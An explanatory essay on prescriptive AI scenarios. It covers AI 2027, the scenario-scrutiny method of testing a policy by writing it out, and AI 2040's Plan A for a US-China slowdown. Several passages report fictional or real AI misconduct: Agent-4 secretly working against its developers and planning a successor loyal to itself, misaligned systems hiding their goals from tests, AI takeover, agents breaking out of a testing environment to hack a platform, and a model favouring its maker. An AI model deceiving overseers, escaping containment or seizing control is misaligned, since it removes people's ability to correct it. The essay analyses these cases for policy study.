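# Prescriptive scenarios for the intelligence explosion: testing a plan by writing it as a dated story

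## Forecasting, exploring and prescribing: the kinds of AI scenario

A prescriptive scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of what its authors think should happen, not what they expect to happen. In AI policy, people write such stories about the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do most AI research, so that each generation helps build the next one faster. The fullest example is *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, published in July 2026. It runs to 2040 and recommends how the United States, China and other countries should handle the arrival of AI that outperforms people at almost everything.

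A long, dated story is an odd way to advise governments, which usually get a memo, a bill or a white paper. The case for it is that the writer has to work out details that a one-line recommendation in a memo can omit. For a treaty, these include who signs it, in which year, what they were afraid of, and why they keep to it when they could gain by cheating. Forecasts and exploratory scenarios, the older kinds of AI scenario, make different demands on the writer.

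### A period that may last only months

Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. An intelligence explosion is one route to it, and its speed depends partly on compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, mainly specialised chips in data centres. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. People can correct a system while they can still judge what it produces, but the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, says a lasting solution has to work even "at capability levels where humans can no longer provide accurate feedback".

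The scenario that preceded Plan A, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, measures how much AI speeds up research with a multiplier. If a company makes as much progress in one week with AI help as it would make in a week and a half without, the multiplier is 1.5. In the story, the leading company reaches 1.5 in early 2026, 4 in March 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September. The multiplier covers only algorithms, meaning better training methods, to which *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress. The other half comes from additional compute, and the supply of chips in the story keeps growing at its normal rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up overall progress only about fivefold, since half of it runs ten times as fast and half at the old pace. Diminishing returns also limit the speedup. If human researchers would have run into them after five to ten years, researchers working a hundred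 times as fast run into them after 18 to 37 days.

On those assumptions, the story goes from an AI that can do any coding job in AI research, in March 2027, to superintelligence in December. The authors thought it plausible that the year's progress would run up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

Most of that range is short by government standards. In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) thinks the world could pass from ordinary politics to the control of a superintelligence within a year or two, and that even a nimble and competent government would struggle to respond in that time. He borrows the economist Milton Friedman's idea that real political change happens in crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready when one comes shapes the future.

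The need for alignment research makes the timing worse. In a July 2026 interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said that a few months would probably not be enough to solve alignment. A clever system with the wrong goals might realize this and hide it, so developers can't rely on testing for the failure, fixing it and testing again. They may also have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence and start some training runs over. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone would solve alignment in a decade. His median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028.

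All this depends on the premise that superintelligence may come soon, which many people reject. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found Plan A so implausible that he was not sure where to start. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), collects that reaction and many others. Mowshowitz thinks Lee is wrong, but agrees that anyone who expects no superintelligence soon should oppose a plan like this one and say so. That seems right about adopting the plan, which would be expensive. Writing a plan takes far fewer resources, and a reader who gives a fast explosion even a one-in-ten chance has some reason to want one ready.

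### What will happen, and what could

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) distinguishes between possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures. Forecasters try to identify the probable future. Exploratory scenarios describe several plausible futures for people who need to know what could happen. A prescriptive scenario describes a preferred future and how to reach it.

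Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, explained in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give people a specific hypothesis to examine, even when that version is unlikely. If a story contains ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all of them come true is about 11%. A careful forecaster who writes a long story therefore expects it to be wrong somewhere, and usually in many places.

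AI is also hard to forecast. The research group Convergence Analysis reviewed the record of AI forecasts and found little reason for confidence in them. AI experts disagree widely with one another, and their answers shift with the wording of the question. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasters on the website Metaculus only narrowly beat chance, though a separate analysis of other AI questions on the site found better results. A later tournament brought experienced forecasters together with specialists and rewarded them for persuading each other, but after months of debate their estimates of the danger from AI had still not converged. Convergence Analysis recommends complementing forecasting with scenario planning, which tests a strategy against several possible futures instead of relying on one.

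The Government Office for Science scenarios, published in June 2026, are for planning of this kind. The office first built such scenarios in 2023, with the help of more than 70 experts. It picked five uncertainties about AI and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It discarded the incoherent ones, and the experts voted for five of the remaining 13. For the 2026 update, the office split one of the uncertainties in two, because a single scale had covered both how widely people use AI and how it affects their jobs. The five new scenarios range from Slow Burn, in which progress slows and security measures contain most harms, to Take-Off, in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, misaligned systems pose severe risks, and competitors racing each other neglect safety.

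The office deliberately left British policy out of the stories. A department can test a plan by adding it to each story and working out what changes, which would be hard if the story already contained a government response. The office also doesn't estimate how likely each story is. Both choices suit a tool that every department is supposed to share. But a minister who reads Take-Off learns how bad 2030 could be and has to work out a response without help from the story.

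*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios with two endings each. It organises them by whether automated research drives rapid growth in capability or progress levels off, and by whether one actor dominates or many compete. To develop the scenarios, the Centre started from 25 factors, cut them to nine and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. It then discarded the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, it ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, reasoning that neither government would treat AI as a security priority without the rapid gains such research brings.

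One of the nine switches is a binding international agreement that restricts AI development above some threshold and includes at least 20 countries and regions, among them the United States, the EU and China. A switch is enough for exploration, because the analyst only has to turn it on and look at the world that follows. But anyone who wants such an agreement also needs to know who would propose it, what each side would get and how inspectors would catch cheating, and the switch leaves these out.

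The endings can depend on things that nobody in the story controls. In the Plateau scenario, the company FrontierAI bets on one last enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors pull out, and AI becomes a modest and useful tool. In the other, the run succeeds. A rival soon releases a comparable model for anyone to download, a research collective removes its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. The scenario helps a government prepare for either result but does little to help it bring about the one it prefers.

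### What should happen

People who plan towards a preferred future often work by backcasting. They fix the end state they want, ask what would have to be true shortly before it, and repeat the question until they reach the present and a list of things to start on now. The Canadian researcher John Robinson named the method in the early 1980s, in work on energy policy. A well-known example is the International Energy Agency's *Net Zero by 2050*, a 2021 roadmap that the AI Futures Project links to as a precedent for its own work. The agency starts from an energy system with no net carbon emissions in 2050 and derives dated milestones, including an end to sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2035.

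Backcasting assumes from the start that the story reaches its goal. Its weakness is that nothing in the method checks whether the people in the story would want to take each step. An energy planner can use costs and construction times to check that the milestones are realistic. A plan for AI depends on what rival governments and companies choose to do, so the missing check matters much more.

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, ran a worldbuilding contest in this spirit. Entrants had to describe a hopeful world in 2045 in which AI with human-level general abilities had existed for at least five years. They wrote a year-by-year timeline from 2022 and short stories of daily life. The contest got people to picture a good outcome in some detail, which few had tried. But its rules let entrants assume the hardest part. They stipulated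 that there had been no major war or global catastrophe and that the United States, the EU and China had kept an uneasy balance of power, a balance that a plan would have to bring about.

In the same year, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the word "nearcasting" for answering strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world much like today's. He imagined a company called Magma that is close to building such a system with familiar methods, and worked through what it should do to align the system and when it should deploy it. Under this assumption, nobody has to guess at the institutions or technology of 2045, so the advice can be specific. His analysis covers one actor's decisions over a short period, and he did not extend it into a dated history in which governments respond.

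Convergence Analysis calls accounts of how the world avoids catastrophe "theories of victory", and found much less published work on them than on the ways AI could go wrong. It argues that theories of victory may be more useful, because it is easier to design a strategy for reaching one outcome than for avoiding many. It also suggests that the risk of existential catastrophe must keep falling in a good end state, a test that many hopeful visions would fail. If the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within a century is about 63%.

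In August 2025 the Foresight Institute launched two scenarios for the future of AI. Nearly every expert it had interviewed preferred the one called "Tool AI", at least for the near term. Stating that preference is much easier than explaining how governments and companies with reasons to build something else would come to settle for Tool AI.

### AI 2027 and the path it left out

AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was a forecast. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and Alexander rewrote it in livelier prose. In an interview, jasmi.news' *daniel kokotaljo*, Kokotajlo responded to the charge that it is just science fiction. He said that most fiction aims to entertain or to win an argument, whereas this was his best guess at what would actually happen.

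The authors wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then kept working out what would happen next and writing it until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. They were not aiming for any particular conclusion. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), the group had spent nearly a year honing hundreds of predictions before it brought in Alexander to help turn them into a narrative.

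The authors also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs through a crisis, turn by turn. They took comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance or technical work. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page has different figures, with more than a dozen exercises behind the scenario, over 30 in all, and hundreds of reviewers. By either count, this was a lot of checking for a piece of this kind. The authors say that the research and the games forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are when they discuss the subject.

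The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its own AI to speed up its research, and DeepCent, a Chinese competitor that has an OpenBrain model stolen by Chinese spies. By September 2027 OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and the company's human staff can barely follow. Tests suggest Agent-4 is quietly working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it, with only circumstantial evidence against it and DeepCent two months behind.

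The story splits there into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues and AI takes over. In the "slowdown" ending, humans stay in control, and the AI Futures Project's launch post, *Our first project*, describes the result as "utopia (sort of)".

The authors reached the race ending first, by following what seemed most plausible to them at each step. They then returned to the committee's decision and looked for the most likely way that humans could keep control from there, which took several attempts. The slowdown ending is therefore a conditional forecast of how things would probably go right after that decision, assuming they do go right.

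AI 2027 says plainly that its slowdown ending is not a recommendation. Its authors preferred slowing down to racing at the fork, but they did not endorse many of the choices in either branch, and they said that their own advice would be quite different. Anyone trying to reach a good outcome would have wanted to act much earlier, because by the time the committee meets, a rival has a stolen model and OpenBrain's research depends on a system that its own safety team wants to switch off. The authors did not want the slowdown ending's outcome either. When they introduced Plan A, they described the outcomes of AI 2027 as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and the second fits the slowdown ending, where very few humans hold control.

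Readers took the date in the title of AI 2027 as a firmer prediction than its authors intended. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to match humans across the board, but their median estimates were somewhat later, and they added a note saying so in November 2025. Rodriguez and Cox put the scenario's readership in the millions, including Vice President JD Vance, and Alexander credits it with foreseeing the rise of coding agents in early 2026.

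AI 2027 did not tell those readers what they could do. In a comment on the AI Futures Project launch post, a software developer asked how an ordinary person with no power or money could influence any of this. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, considers it a strong criticism that AI 2027 laid out two scenarios without saying what people should do or offering a practical path forward. He thinks the slowdown ending was closer to a desperate gamble than a strategy, and was included to show that a good result was possible in theory.

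The AI Futures Project knowingly left policy recommendations out of AI 2027. The scenario promised them in later work, although its launch post said only that the group might write about what should be done. The group's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* called AI 2027 descriptive and committed to a prescriptive scenario as the next big project, showing roughly how the American government should act. According to the *AI 2040* launch post, that project took most of the group's time for a year. Axios' *First look* (2026) introduced the result as a "new prescription" from a group that its readers knew for dire predictions.

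Plan A still contains a good deal of forecasting. The authors recommend that governments adopt the plan and do not expect them to, but the story's account of the plan's effects is their real prediction. Alexander explains that the United States makes good choices because the authors decided that it would, while every other country, including China, behaves as they think it really would, which includes trying to thwart the Americans whenever that serves its interests.

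## Scenario scrutiny: how a policy is tested by writing it out

Plan A uses its story to test the plan, so it had to predict the plan's effects honestly. The AI Futures Project described this kind of test, which it called scenario scrutiny, in October 2025, nine months before publishing Plan A. Someone with a policy tries to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and notes where the story stops being plausible. The group thinks many proposals for handling advanced AI fail this test. It also thinks the exercise can improve a proposal, since an author who finds a weak point can often repair it.

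Scenario scrutiny follows a single plan through one future in detail. Scenario planning, which Convergence Analysis recommends in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, has a similar name but compares strategies across several futures.

### The procedure

The October 2025 post explains the idea through examples and has no numbered steps, but its advice amounts to this:

1. State the policy concretely enough that somebody could carry it out.
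2. Fix a starting world: the date, what AI can do, who is ahead and by how much, and what each government and company wants.
3. Write the next event, with the policy in force.
4. Ask the equilibrium question: is every actor doing what best serves its interests, and if not, why not?
5. Repeat from the new situation until the story reaches an ending.
6. Go back and vary the assumptions with "what if" questions.

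The most important question is whether the world is in equilibrium, here meaning that every actor has already taken all the actions that best serve its interests, given its constraints and what everyone else is doing. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own move.

In an invented example, two countries have agreed to pause AI development. One would gain 10 units of whatever it values by carrying on in secret without being caught, and would lose 30 if the other caught it. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, cheating is worth 10 × (1 − *p*) − 30 × *p* on average, which is positive whenever *p* is below 25%. A writer who has the country honour the pause must therefore explain why the chance of detection is above 25%, why the penalty is heavier, or why the country hasn't noticed that it could gain by cheating.

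Real actors miss opportunities because they fail to coordinate, don't know enough, or never think of an option. The authors allow this in a story as long as the writer gives the reason.

The "what if" questions test assumptions that the writer made without much thought. What if alignment is much harder than expected? What if the head of the leading company secretly wants to be a dictator? What if powerful AI takes longer to arrive, and China has time to build its own chip supply chain? Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, asked others to test Plan A this way, by writing versions that keep its outline but change one large assumption. One such version would slow AI mainly by limiting compute, whereas Plan A relies more on restricting algorithms.

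### What the writing exposes

The authors list six weaknesses the exercise can reveal. One is that a proposal may be an "applause light", their term for a proposal with almost no content. Hardly anyone objects to the democratic, multinational development of human-level AI, but a person who writes it as a story has to decide which countries belong, how they vote, where the chips are and what happens when a member wants to leave. The authors don't think every call for multinational development is an applause light, and a supporter who discovers the gaps can fill them.

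Retraining programmes are their example of a bad analogy. Past automation made countries richer, and displaced workers moved into jobs that the new technology created, so a government might plan to pay for retraining again. In the story, though, AI takes over all knowledge work, and office workers move to manual jobs or to jobs where customers want a human. The writer has to say whether there are enough of these jobs, and how long automated researchers need to solve robotics and automate the manual work too. The AI Futures Project had already put the policy into AI 2027. In August 2027 the White House placates the public with job training and unemployment insurance and then concentrates on the arms race, and the training has no bearing on the crisis that breaks out a month later. How bad the analogy is depends on how quickly robotics advances. If capable robots took another twenty years,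 retraining could keep many workers employed until they retire.

People who want to beat China to human-level AI often leave out what they would do afterwards. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks them "then what?", and the AI Futures Project borrows the question. Suppose the United States gets there a year early, and China's leaders declare an emergency and start catching up. America could spend the year hacking or bombing Chinese AI projects, license the technology to China in exchange for peace, or enjoy fast economic growth until the rival systems arrive. Gwern thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have faced the same question once it was clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious bomb programme, since an American bomb would make everyone else want one. He also rejects the answer that the AIs will think of something, because they can't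 help if the government is unwilling to carry out any plan that would work.

Supporters of a race could reply that an intelligence explosion might turn a year's lead into superintelligence, so that China never catches up. An author who writes this into the story must then say whether anyone still controls the superintelligence and, if so, what they do with it.

A proposal can also depend on somebody passing up an advantage for no stated reason. Supporters of a treaty, for example, may forget that its signatories would otherwise be racing and are probably looking for a way out. Domestic laws can have the same problem. In *Red Teaming AI Legislation* (2024), Neil Chilson examined SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". Chilson, a former senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, asked what a prosecutor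 who wanted a big win would do with the bill. In his story, set in 2030, a security company checks a software update with an AI tool that misses a fault. The update stops millions of computers from starting and does $400 million of damage. The bill's threshold was $500 million, but the prosecutor argues that a clause on harms of "comparable severity" covers the case. He goes after the developer of the underlying model, which is richer and better known than the small firm that made the tool.

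Chilson opposed the bill and was looking for ways it could go wrong. In scenario scrutiny, a policy's supporters have the less comfortable task of writing a story in which it goes right. The AI Futures Project suspects that people rarely do this because they might find awkward problems in their favourite policies, and because testing a rival's policy is a lot of work for little rhetorical gain.

The group found an inconsistency in its own plan by writing it out. In the scenario, the United States and China agreed to a pause, but the group noticed that much of the technology for verifying one did not exist, so it added a crash programme to develop it.

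### Strict liability in September 2027

A policy can be concrete, consistent and realistic about incentives and still miss the main problem. The authors use legal liability for AI developers as an example.

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that American law falls short partly because it requires victims to prove negligence. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if nobody can show that the developer was careless. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to spend more on preventing them.

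Suppose Congress passes strict liability in 2026 and the rest of AI 2027 unfolds. The law may do some good early on. In July 2027, OpenBrain releases a cheap public model called Agent-3-mini, although outside testers have found that a modified version gives amateurs alarmingly good help with designing a bioweapon. A company that could face lawsuits after an attack might hold the model back.

In September OpenBrain is instead deciding whether to keep using Agent-4, which it runs only internally. The safety team wants to shelve it and have the older Agent-3 design a more transparent successor, but that would cripple the company's research while DeepCent is close behind.

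The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects this choice. Agent-4 has not yet harmed anyone outside the company, so nobody can sue. If it takes over, no court will be left to award damages. The authors argue that the next line of the story can't plausibly begin "Thankfully, Congress passed a law in 2026".

The courts would survive a smaller catastrophe, but a company can't pay out more than it has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for the harm it causes, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether the leading AI developers are judgment-proof. Such firms take too little care because they would never bear the full cost of a disaster. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 10% risk of doing $100 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 trillion. The company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is $100 billion, or 1% of the expected harm.

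The equilibrium question raises further problems for liability. DeepCent has little to fear from American courts and benefits from any delay the law causes at OpenBrain. In the story, the White House believes losing to China would be a catastrophe, so it has a strong reason to shield OpenBrain from lawsuits. A writer who wants liability to stop Agent-4 has to explain why the president lets that happen.

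Supporters of liability might reply that this story is about the wrong danger. If the main danger is terrorists or criminals misusing AI, the courts would survive, victims could sue, and developers would have good reason to invest in safeguards. The paper welcomes this reply because the debate is then about which future is more plausible, and a concrete story helps people have that debate. It is more concerned about people who expect a race and misaligned AI but recommend liability anyway.

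Another reply is that liability is one part of a package and was never meant to solve everything. The authors say that scenario scrutiny is most useful for grand plans, but they also offer a version for marginal policies. The writer describes the future that seems most likely, adds the policy and checks whether anything changes. It's acceptable if the ending stays the same. The writer then looks for a story in which the policy does matter, and asks how likely that story is and how much the original had to be distorted to produce it.

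A commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) proposes a form of liability that suits this second test better. Because nobody could enforce a judgment after an uninsurable catastrophe, it recommends making developers pay for the risk earlier, through punitive damages for near-misses, in which a system does limited harm but could easily have done far more.

In AI 2027 this still fails, because OpenBrain has no near-miss for a court to punish. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* contrasts a system that reveals its misalignment in a small incident with a more aware one that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to break free. Agent-4 resembles the second system, doing its work while planning to build a successor loyal to Agent-4. Weil concedes that if the worst threats are unlikely to produce near-misses first, liability probably won't deter companies enough.

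A story that includes near-misses is less contrived now than it was in October 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kokotajlo discussed the incident the next month on Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws*. If incidents like this are common, punitive damages could change how companies behave long before anyone builds an Agent-4. Companies might learn to prevent the small incidents without addressing the larger danger. Even so, liability for near-misses seems to do fairly well as a marginal policy.

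Some advocates want more from liability. A talk by Weil at Harvard in February 2026 included the case for it as "the central pillar of AI governance" (Harvard, 2026). That is a claim about a grand plan, and it holds only if liability would help with the September decision. Weil's framework also requires developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. This could have some effect on Agent-4, because an insurer can refuse cover before anything goes wrong. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* uses about $20 billion as a sum that insurers could feasibly cover, and an insurer with that limit has no reason to care about damage above it. The White House would also have the same motive to waive the insurance requirement.

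### What a pass or a failure means

The authors consider a plausible story necessary for a good policy, but not sufficient. They regard it as a serious warning if a policy's supporters can't write a story in which it solves the hard problems. They compare this to bidding for a building contract. The client can reasonably require a blueprint, a cost breakdown and structural calculations from every bidder. Submitting them doesn't guarantee the contract, but it helps the client spot unrealistic bids.

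Failing to write a story in which a policy works doesn't prove that the policy is bad. The writer may lack imagination or know too little about Chinese politics, and someone else may find a story that works. But the failure does give the policy's supporters a specific gap to fill. A success can be even weaker evidence, because one story covers only one future. A policy that works in a future with a 10% chance of happening could do harm in most of the others.

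Planners also have to take the result seriously. Kokotajlo told Lawfare about a war game Japan held before the Battle of Midway in 1942. The person playing the Americans had their fleet waiting to the north and wrecked the attack. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans wouldn't know the attack was coming. The Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle.

People can also disagree about what is plausible, especially at the start of a story. Plan A begins with governments adopting its recommendations. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a stress test "cannot simply stipulate the political transformation on which that policy depends". A commenter on the October 2025 post made the related point that whoever writes a scenario decides, often without noticing, who has the authority to act, who can overrule them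 and who complies without enforcement.

Friedman is right that assuming adoption leaves a large part of the problem untested. A story that begins with a policy already adopted can show what the policy would do, but not that governments could adopt it. To test that too, the writer would have to begin earlier and apply the equilibrium question to the president, Congress and the companies before any of them has agreed to the policy.

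The AI Futures Project asks critics to compare Plan A with other real plans, not with a fantasy in which nobody has to make hard choices. This request is reasonable but hard to meet. According to Larsen, nobody has publicly gamed out any of the rival proposals in nearly as much depth, and readers can find faults much more easily in a detailed plan than in a short one. Kokotajlo thinks people who expect the world to muddle through without a plan should also describe what that would look like, and he suggests it might look like AI 2027.

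### Leaders who ignore their incentives

A reader of the October 2025 post argued that the equilibrium question "goes out the window with people like Trump". He cited tariffs and incoherent export controls as policies that seemed to come from ego or whim rather than the interests of the country or even a large lobby. He was sure that if Xi Jinping insulted Trump's record on AI on national television, American policy would shift massively, even though neither country's incentives had changed.

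The AI Futures Project replied that it does not believe the world is actually in equilibrium and uses the question as a sanity check. If a plan works only when a major actor goes significantly against its own incentives, that counts against the plan without ruling it out. The author can still argue that this president will probably behave irrationally in the way the plan requires.

That answer deals only with plans that need a leader to be irrational. As the reader's example suggests, a plan may also suit everybody's interests and still collapse because one leader loses his temper. An author can test for this by adding a "what if" question at each step about a leader acting rashly.

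Part of the difficulty goes away if the writer stops treating a country as a single actor. A president who answers an insult with a new policy may damage the country but help himself with his voters. Chilson's prosecutor similarly serves his career, which is only loosely connected to the purpose of the law. Asking the equilibrium question about particular people takes more work, but it makes their behaviour look less irrational.

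### The costs that the authors concede

A story has to pick one path, so it can't easily express doubt, for example by saying that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability". Readers also can't tell which details matter to the argument and which only fill out the story, so they may argue about trivia. The proposed remedy is to add footnotes, expandable boxes and supplementary documents, as was done with AI 2027.

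These additions increase the reading time, which is another drawback of scenarios. A policymaker can take in a list of principles at a glance, but a scenario takes much longer. The authors think a story may still be worth the effort because it is more engaging and easier to understand, but they recommend also giving busy officials a short list of the main ideas.

Writing a scenario can also make its writers overconfident. After working out so much, they may feel that they understand the whole story and overlook the parts they treated superficially. The authors think that abstract arguments leave even more confusion, and that outside reviewers can find some of what remains in a scenario. When a reader asked where to submit tested proposals, the group answered that people should usually publish them.

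The authors consider anchoring perhaps the biggest risk. A person who has described one future in great detail can easily imagine it, so they tend to overrate its likelihood and may design policies that work only in that future. Readers can make the same mistake, as many did with the date in the title of AI 2027. To counter this, the authors recommend choosing policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds and writing many scenarios with different starting conditions and branches.

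Writing many scenarios takes a lot of work if each one is as long as Plan A. The day after Plan A was released, Larsen listed four competing plans he wanted to see written out, including an indefinite halt to frontier AI development and a single international project to build it. According to the October 2025 post, people can test their own proposals with much shorter scenarios. More detail is better, but even one page is better than nothing.

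## AI 2040: Plan A, year by year

The AI Futures Project released Plan A on 9 July 2026, credited to Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Alexander wrote some of the text, though less than he had for AI 2027. He chose not to be listed as an author, partly so that he could write about the plan freely.

The main narrative runs year by year to 2040. Its 17 supplements, including a page of frequently asked questions, explain how inspectors would look for hidden chips, how fast AI would have advanced without an agreement, how the economy would grow, and how countries might divide up space. Short side branches follow other choices the United States could make, and one shows Plan A going wrong. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Plan A by AI 2040*, places the narrative halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty. The reviewer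 largely endorses the advice but expects that the story, like most science fiction, makes the future easier to understand and relate to than it will be.

### What the authors stipulated

AI 2040 assumes that the American government chooses wisely, while everyone else in the story follows their own interests. Semafor's columnist compared the result to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics, personal interest and greed. The comparison is fair for the American leaders, as AI 2040 acknowledges, but less fair for the Chinese leaders, who sign partly because they are losing the race and an enforced tie would suit them.

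The stipulation is also limited to the main recommendations, which one of the supplements lists. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from late July 2026, Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez that readers should take everything else in the story as a prediction.

For example, the United States in the story pays its citizens a dividend from the wealth AI creates, and later pays a smaller one to people in other countries. "AI 2040: Plan A" recommends a dividend with some foreign aid, but the smaller payment to foreigners is only a guess at what American politicians would agree to. Kokotajlo would like the two payments to be equal in the long run. He conceded that readers find it hard to tell the recommendations from the predictions. The group had noticed this problem before the launch, and he thought it could have done more about it by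 publishing later.

In scenario scrutiny, only the predictions test the plan. One prediction in "AI 2040: Plan A" is that China accepts the president's proposal, and the plan fails if it doesn't. According to Alexander, this was one of the parts the authors spent the most time trying to justify.

### 2027 and 2028: an election about AI

In 2027, AI agents become more capable and AI companies earn more, but people still have to direct the agents, even in programming. *AI 2040: Plan A* includes a wishlist for that year of measures the United States could take by itself, such as protecting whistleblowers at AI companies or requiring the companies to use most of their compute to serve customers, which would leave less for research. In 2028, other professions begin to change as software engineering already has. People keep their jobs but spend more of the day managing AI.

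By the 2028 election, AI is the issue voters talk about most, and both candidates try out increasingly dramatic ideas. A commenter on the AI Futures Project launch post noticed that neither candidate proposes a government takeover of the AI companies. The commenter argued that the legal powers exist, that the companies are unpopular, and that a candidate who promised a takeover would appeal to voters more than one who promised regulation. A government that believed superintelligence was near and dangerous would also be unlikely to leave it in private hands.

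This is the equilibrium question applied to a presidential candidate, and the story has no answer because its rule exempts the American government. "AI 2040" can reasonably assume that one president leaves the companies alone. But Plan A relies on competition between private companies until 2040, so it has to assume the same of whoever wins in 2032 and 2036.

The United States and China reach their agreement, the Deal, in 2029. Without it, the companies would have fully automated AI research and built superintelligence in 2030. Kokotajlo's median date for full automation is the end of 2028, so by his estimate there is at least an even chance that an agreement in 2029 would come too late. He told 80,000 Hours that the real 2027 and 2028 could resemble the story but would probably go a bit faster. AI 2040 says it uses these dates because a story needs a concrete timeline. It favors governments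 acting soon because nobody knows how much time is left.

### 2029: the Deal and its four principles

The president elected in 2028 wants to slow AI down, but advisers warn that China would pull ahead if only American companies slowed. The president therefore proposes joint regulation, and China accepts. AI development stops for about six months while the two governments set up ways of checking on each other, including a system for tracking chips. Each country regulates its own companies and can see what the other's companies are doing. If it dislikes what it sees, it can complain, bargain or threaten. Many readers mistook this arrangement for a global regulator, which frustrated Kokotajlo.

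Kokotajlo reduces the Deal to four principles:

1. Buy time. Governments forbid intelligence explosions, so that AI keeps improving at something like the pace of the past couple of decades.
2. Publish research. Companies disclose how they design and train their most advanced models, under the rule of total research transparency.
3. Spread access. Many companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so that nobody has a monopoly on the best AI.
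4. Keep progress reversible. If the Deal collapses, the countries return to roughly the amount of compute they had when they signed it.

Total research transparency requires data centres that train new models to publish logs of their activity. Data centres that serve customers still keep customers' conversations private. Publishing the logs lets outside scientists spot dangerous practices and helps each government check that the other's companies are following the rules. It also shows the public what values a company has put into its AI. Kokotajlo gives the example of an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude advised people choosing between a job they cared about and a better-paid one. Claude was more likely to favour the better-paid job when the employer was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. With the training records open, outsiders could look for signs that the company had introduced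 the bias on purpose.

Wider access mostly follows from slowing AI development and publishing research. During an intelligence explosion, a company six months ahead could end up with vastly more capable AI than its nearest rival. At an ordinary pace, six months is a modest lead, and the rival can read in the published research how the leader did it.

The first three principles together create a new danger. Plan A restricts algorithms more than chips, so companies keep building data centres throughout the slowdown. If the Deal then broke down and the countries started racing again, they would have all the compute they had added since 2029. Kokotajlo estimates that this would be ten or even a hundred times as much as they had at the start. Even if the stock of chips only doubled once a year, it would grow tenfold in a little over three years and a hundredfold in under seven. The renewed race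 would be faster than the one the Deal had stopped, so the Deal would have made things worse. The fourth principle, mutually assured compute destruction, removes this compute overhang by allowing each side to destroy the newer data centres if the Deal fails.

Nobody can take back published research, however. Kokotajlo counts this partly as a benefit, because scientists would know more about alignment than when the Deal began. But everyone would also know more about building powerful AI.

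One commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement thought publishing research was a mistake from the start. The commenter argued that researchers have made most of their progress by freely sharing ideas, as Google did with the transformer, the design that made modern language models possible. The commenter would rather limit advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances, make leaking it a serious crime, and station Chinese and American experts in each other's laboratories. A second commenter objected that if someone discovered an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know it, and each could use it in secret.

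A Plan A author replied that stopping researchers from talking would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter limits if politicians would support them. The disagreement depends largely on whether superintelligence could ever run on modest hardware. If it could, publishing the method would be reckless, and a secret shared by two rival governments would not be much safer. If it needs huge data centres, inspectors can do most of the enforcement and openness is less risky.

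### The early 2030s: raising the ceiling together

After the six-month stop, AI development resumes under a limit on how capable a model may be. The United States and China raise this limit together, by the same amount. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train and sell the models, but in monitored data centres, and people all over the world can use the results. Other countries follow the same rules in return for access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. They have some influence over decisions but no real vote.

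In the story's account of 2031, "although it's supposed to be a slowdown, it doesn't feel like one", and the models are still getting better. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stopped improving today, people would spend the next twenty years working out what to do with it, with an effect comparable to the internet's.

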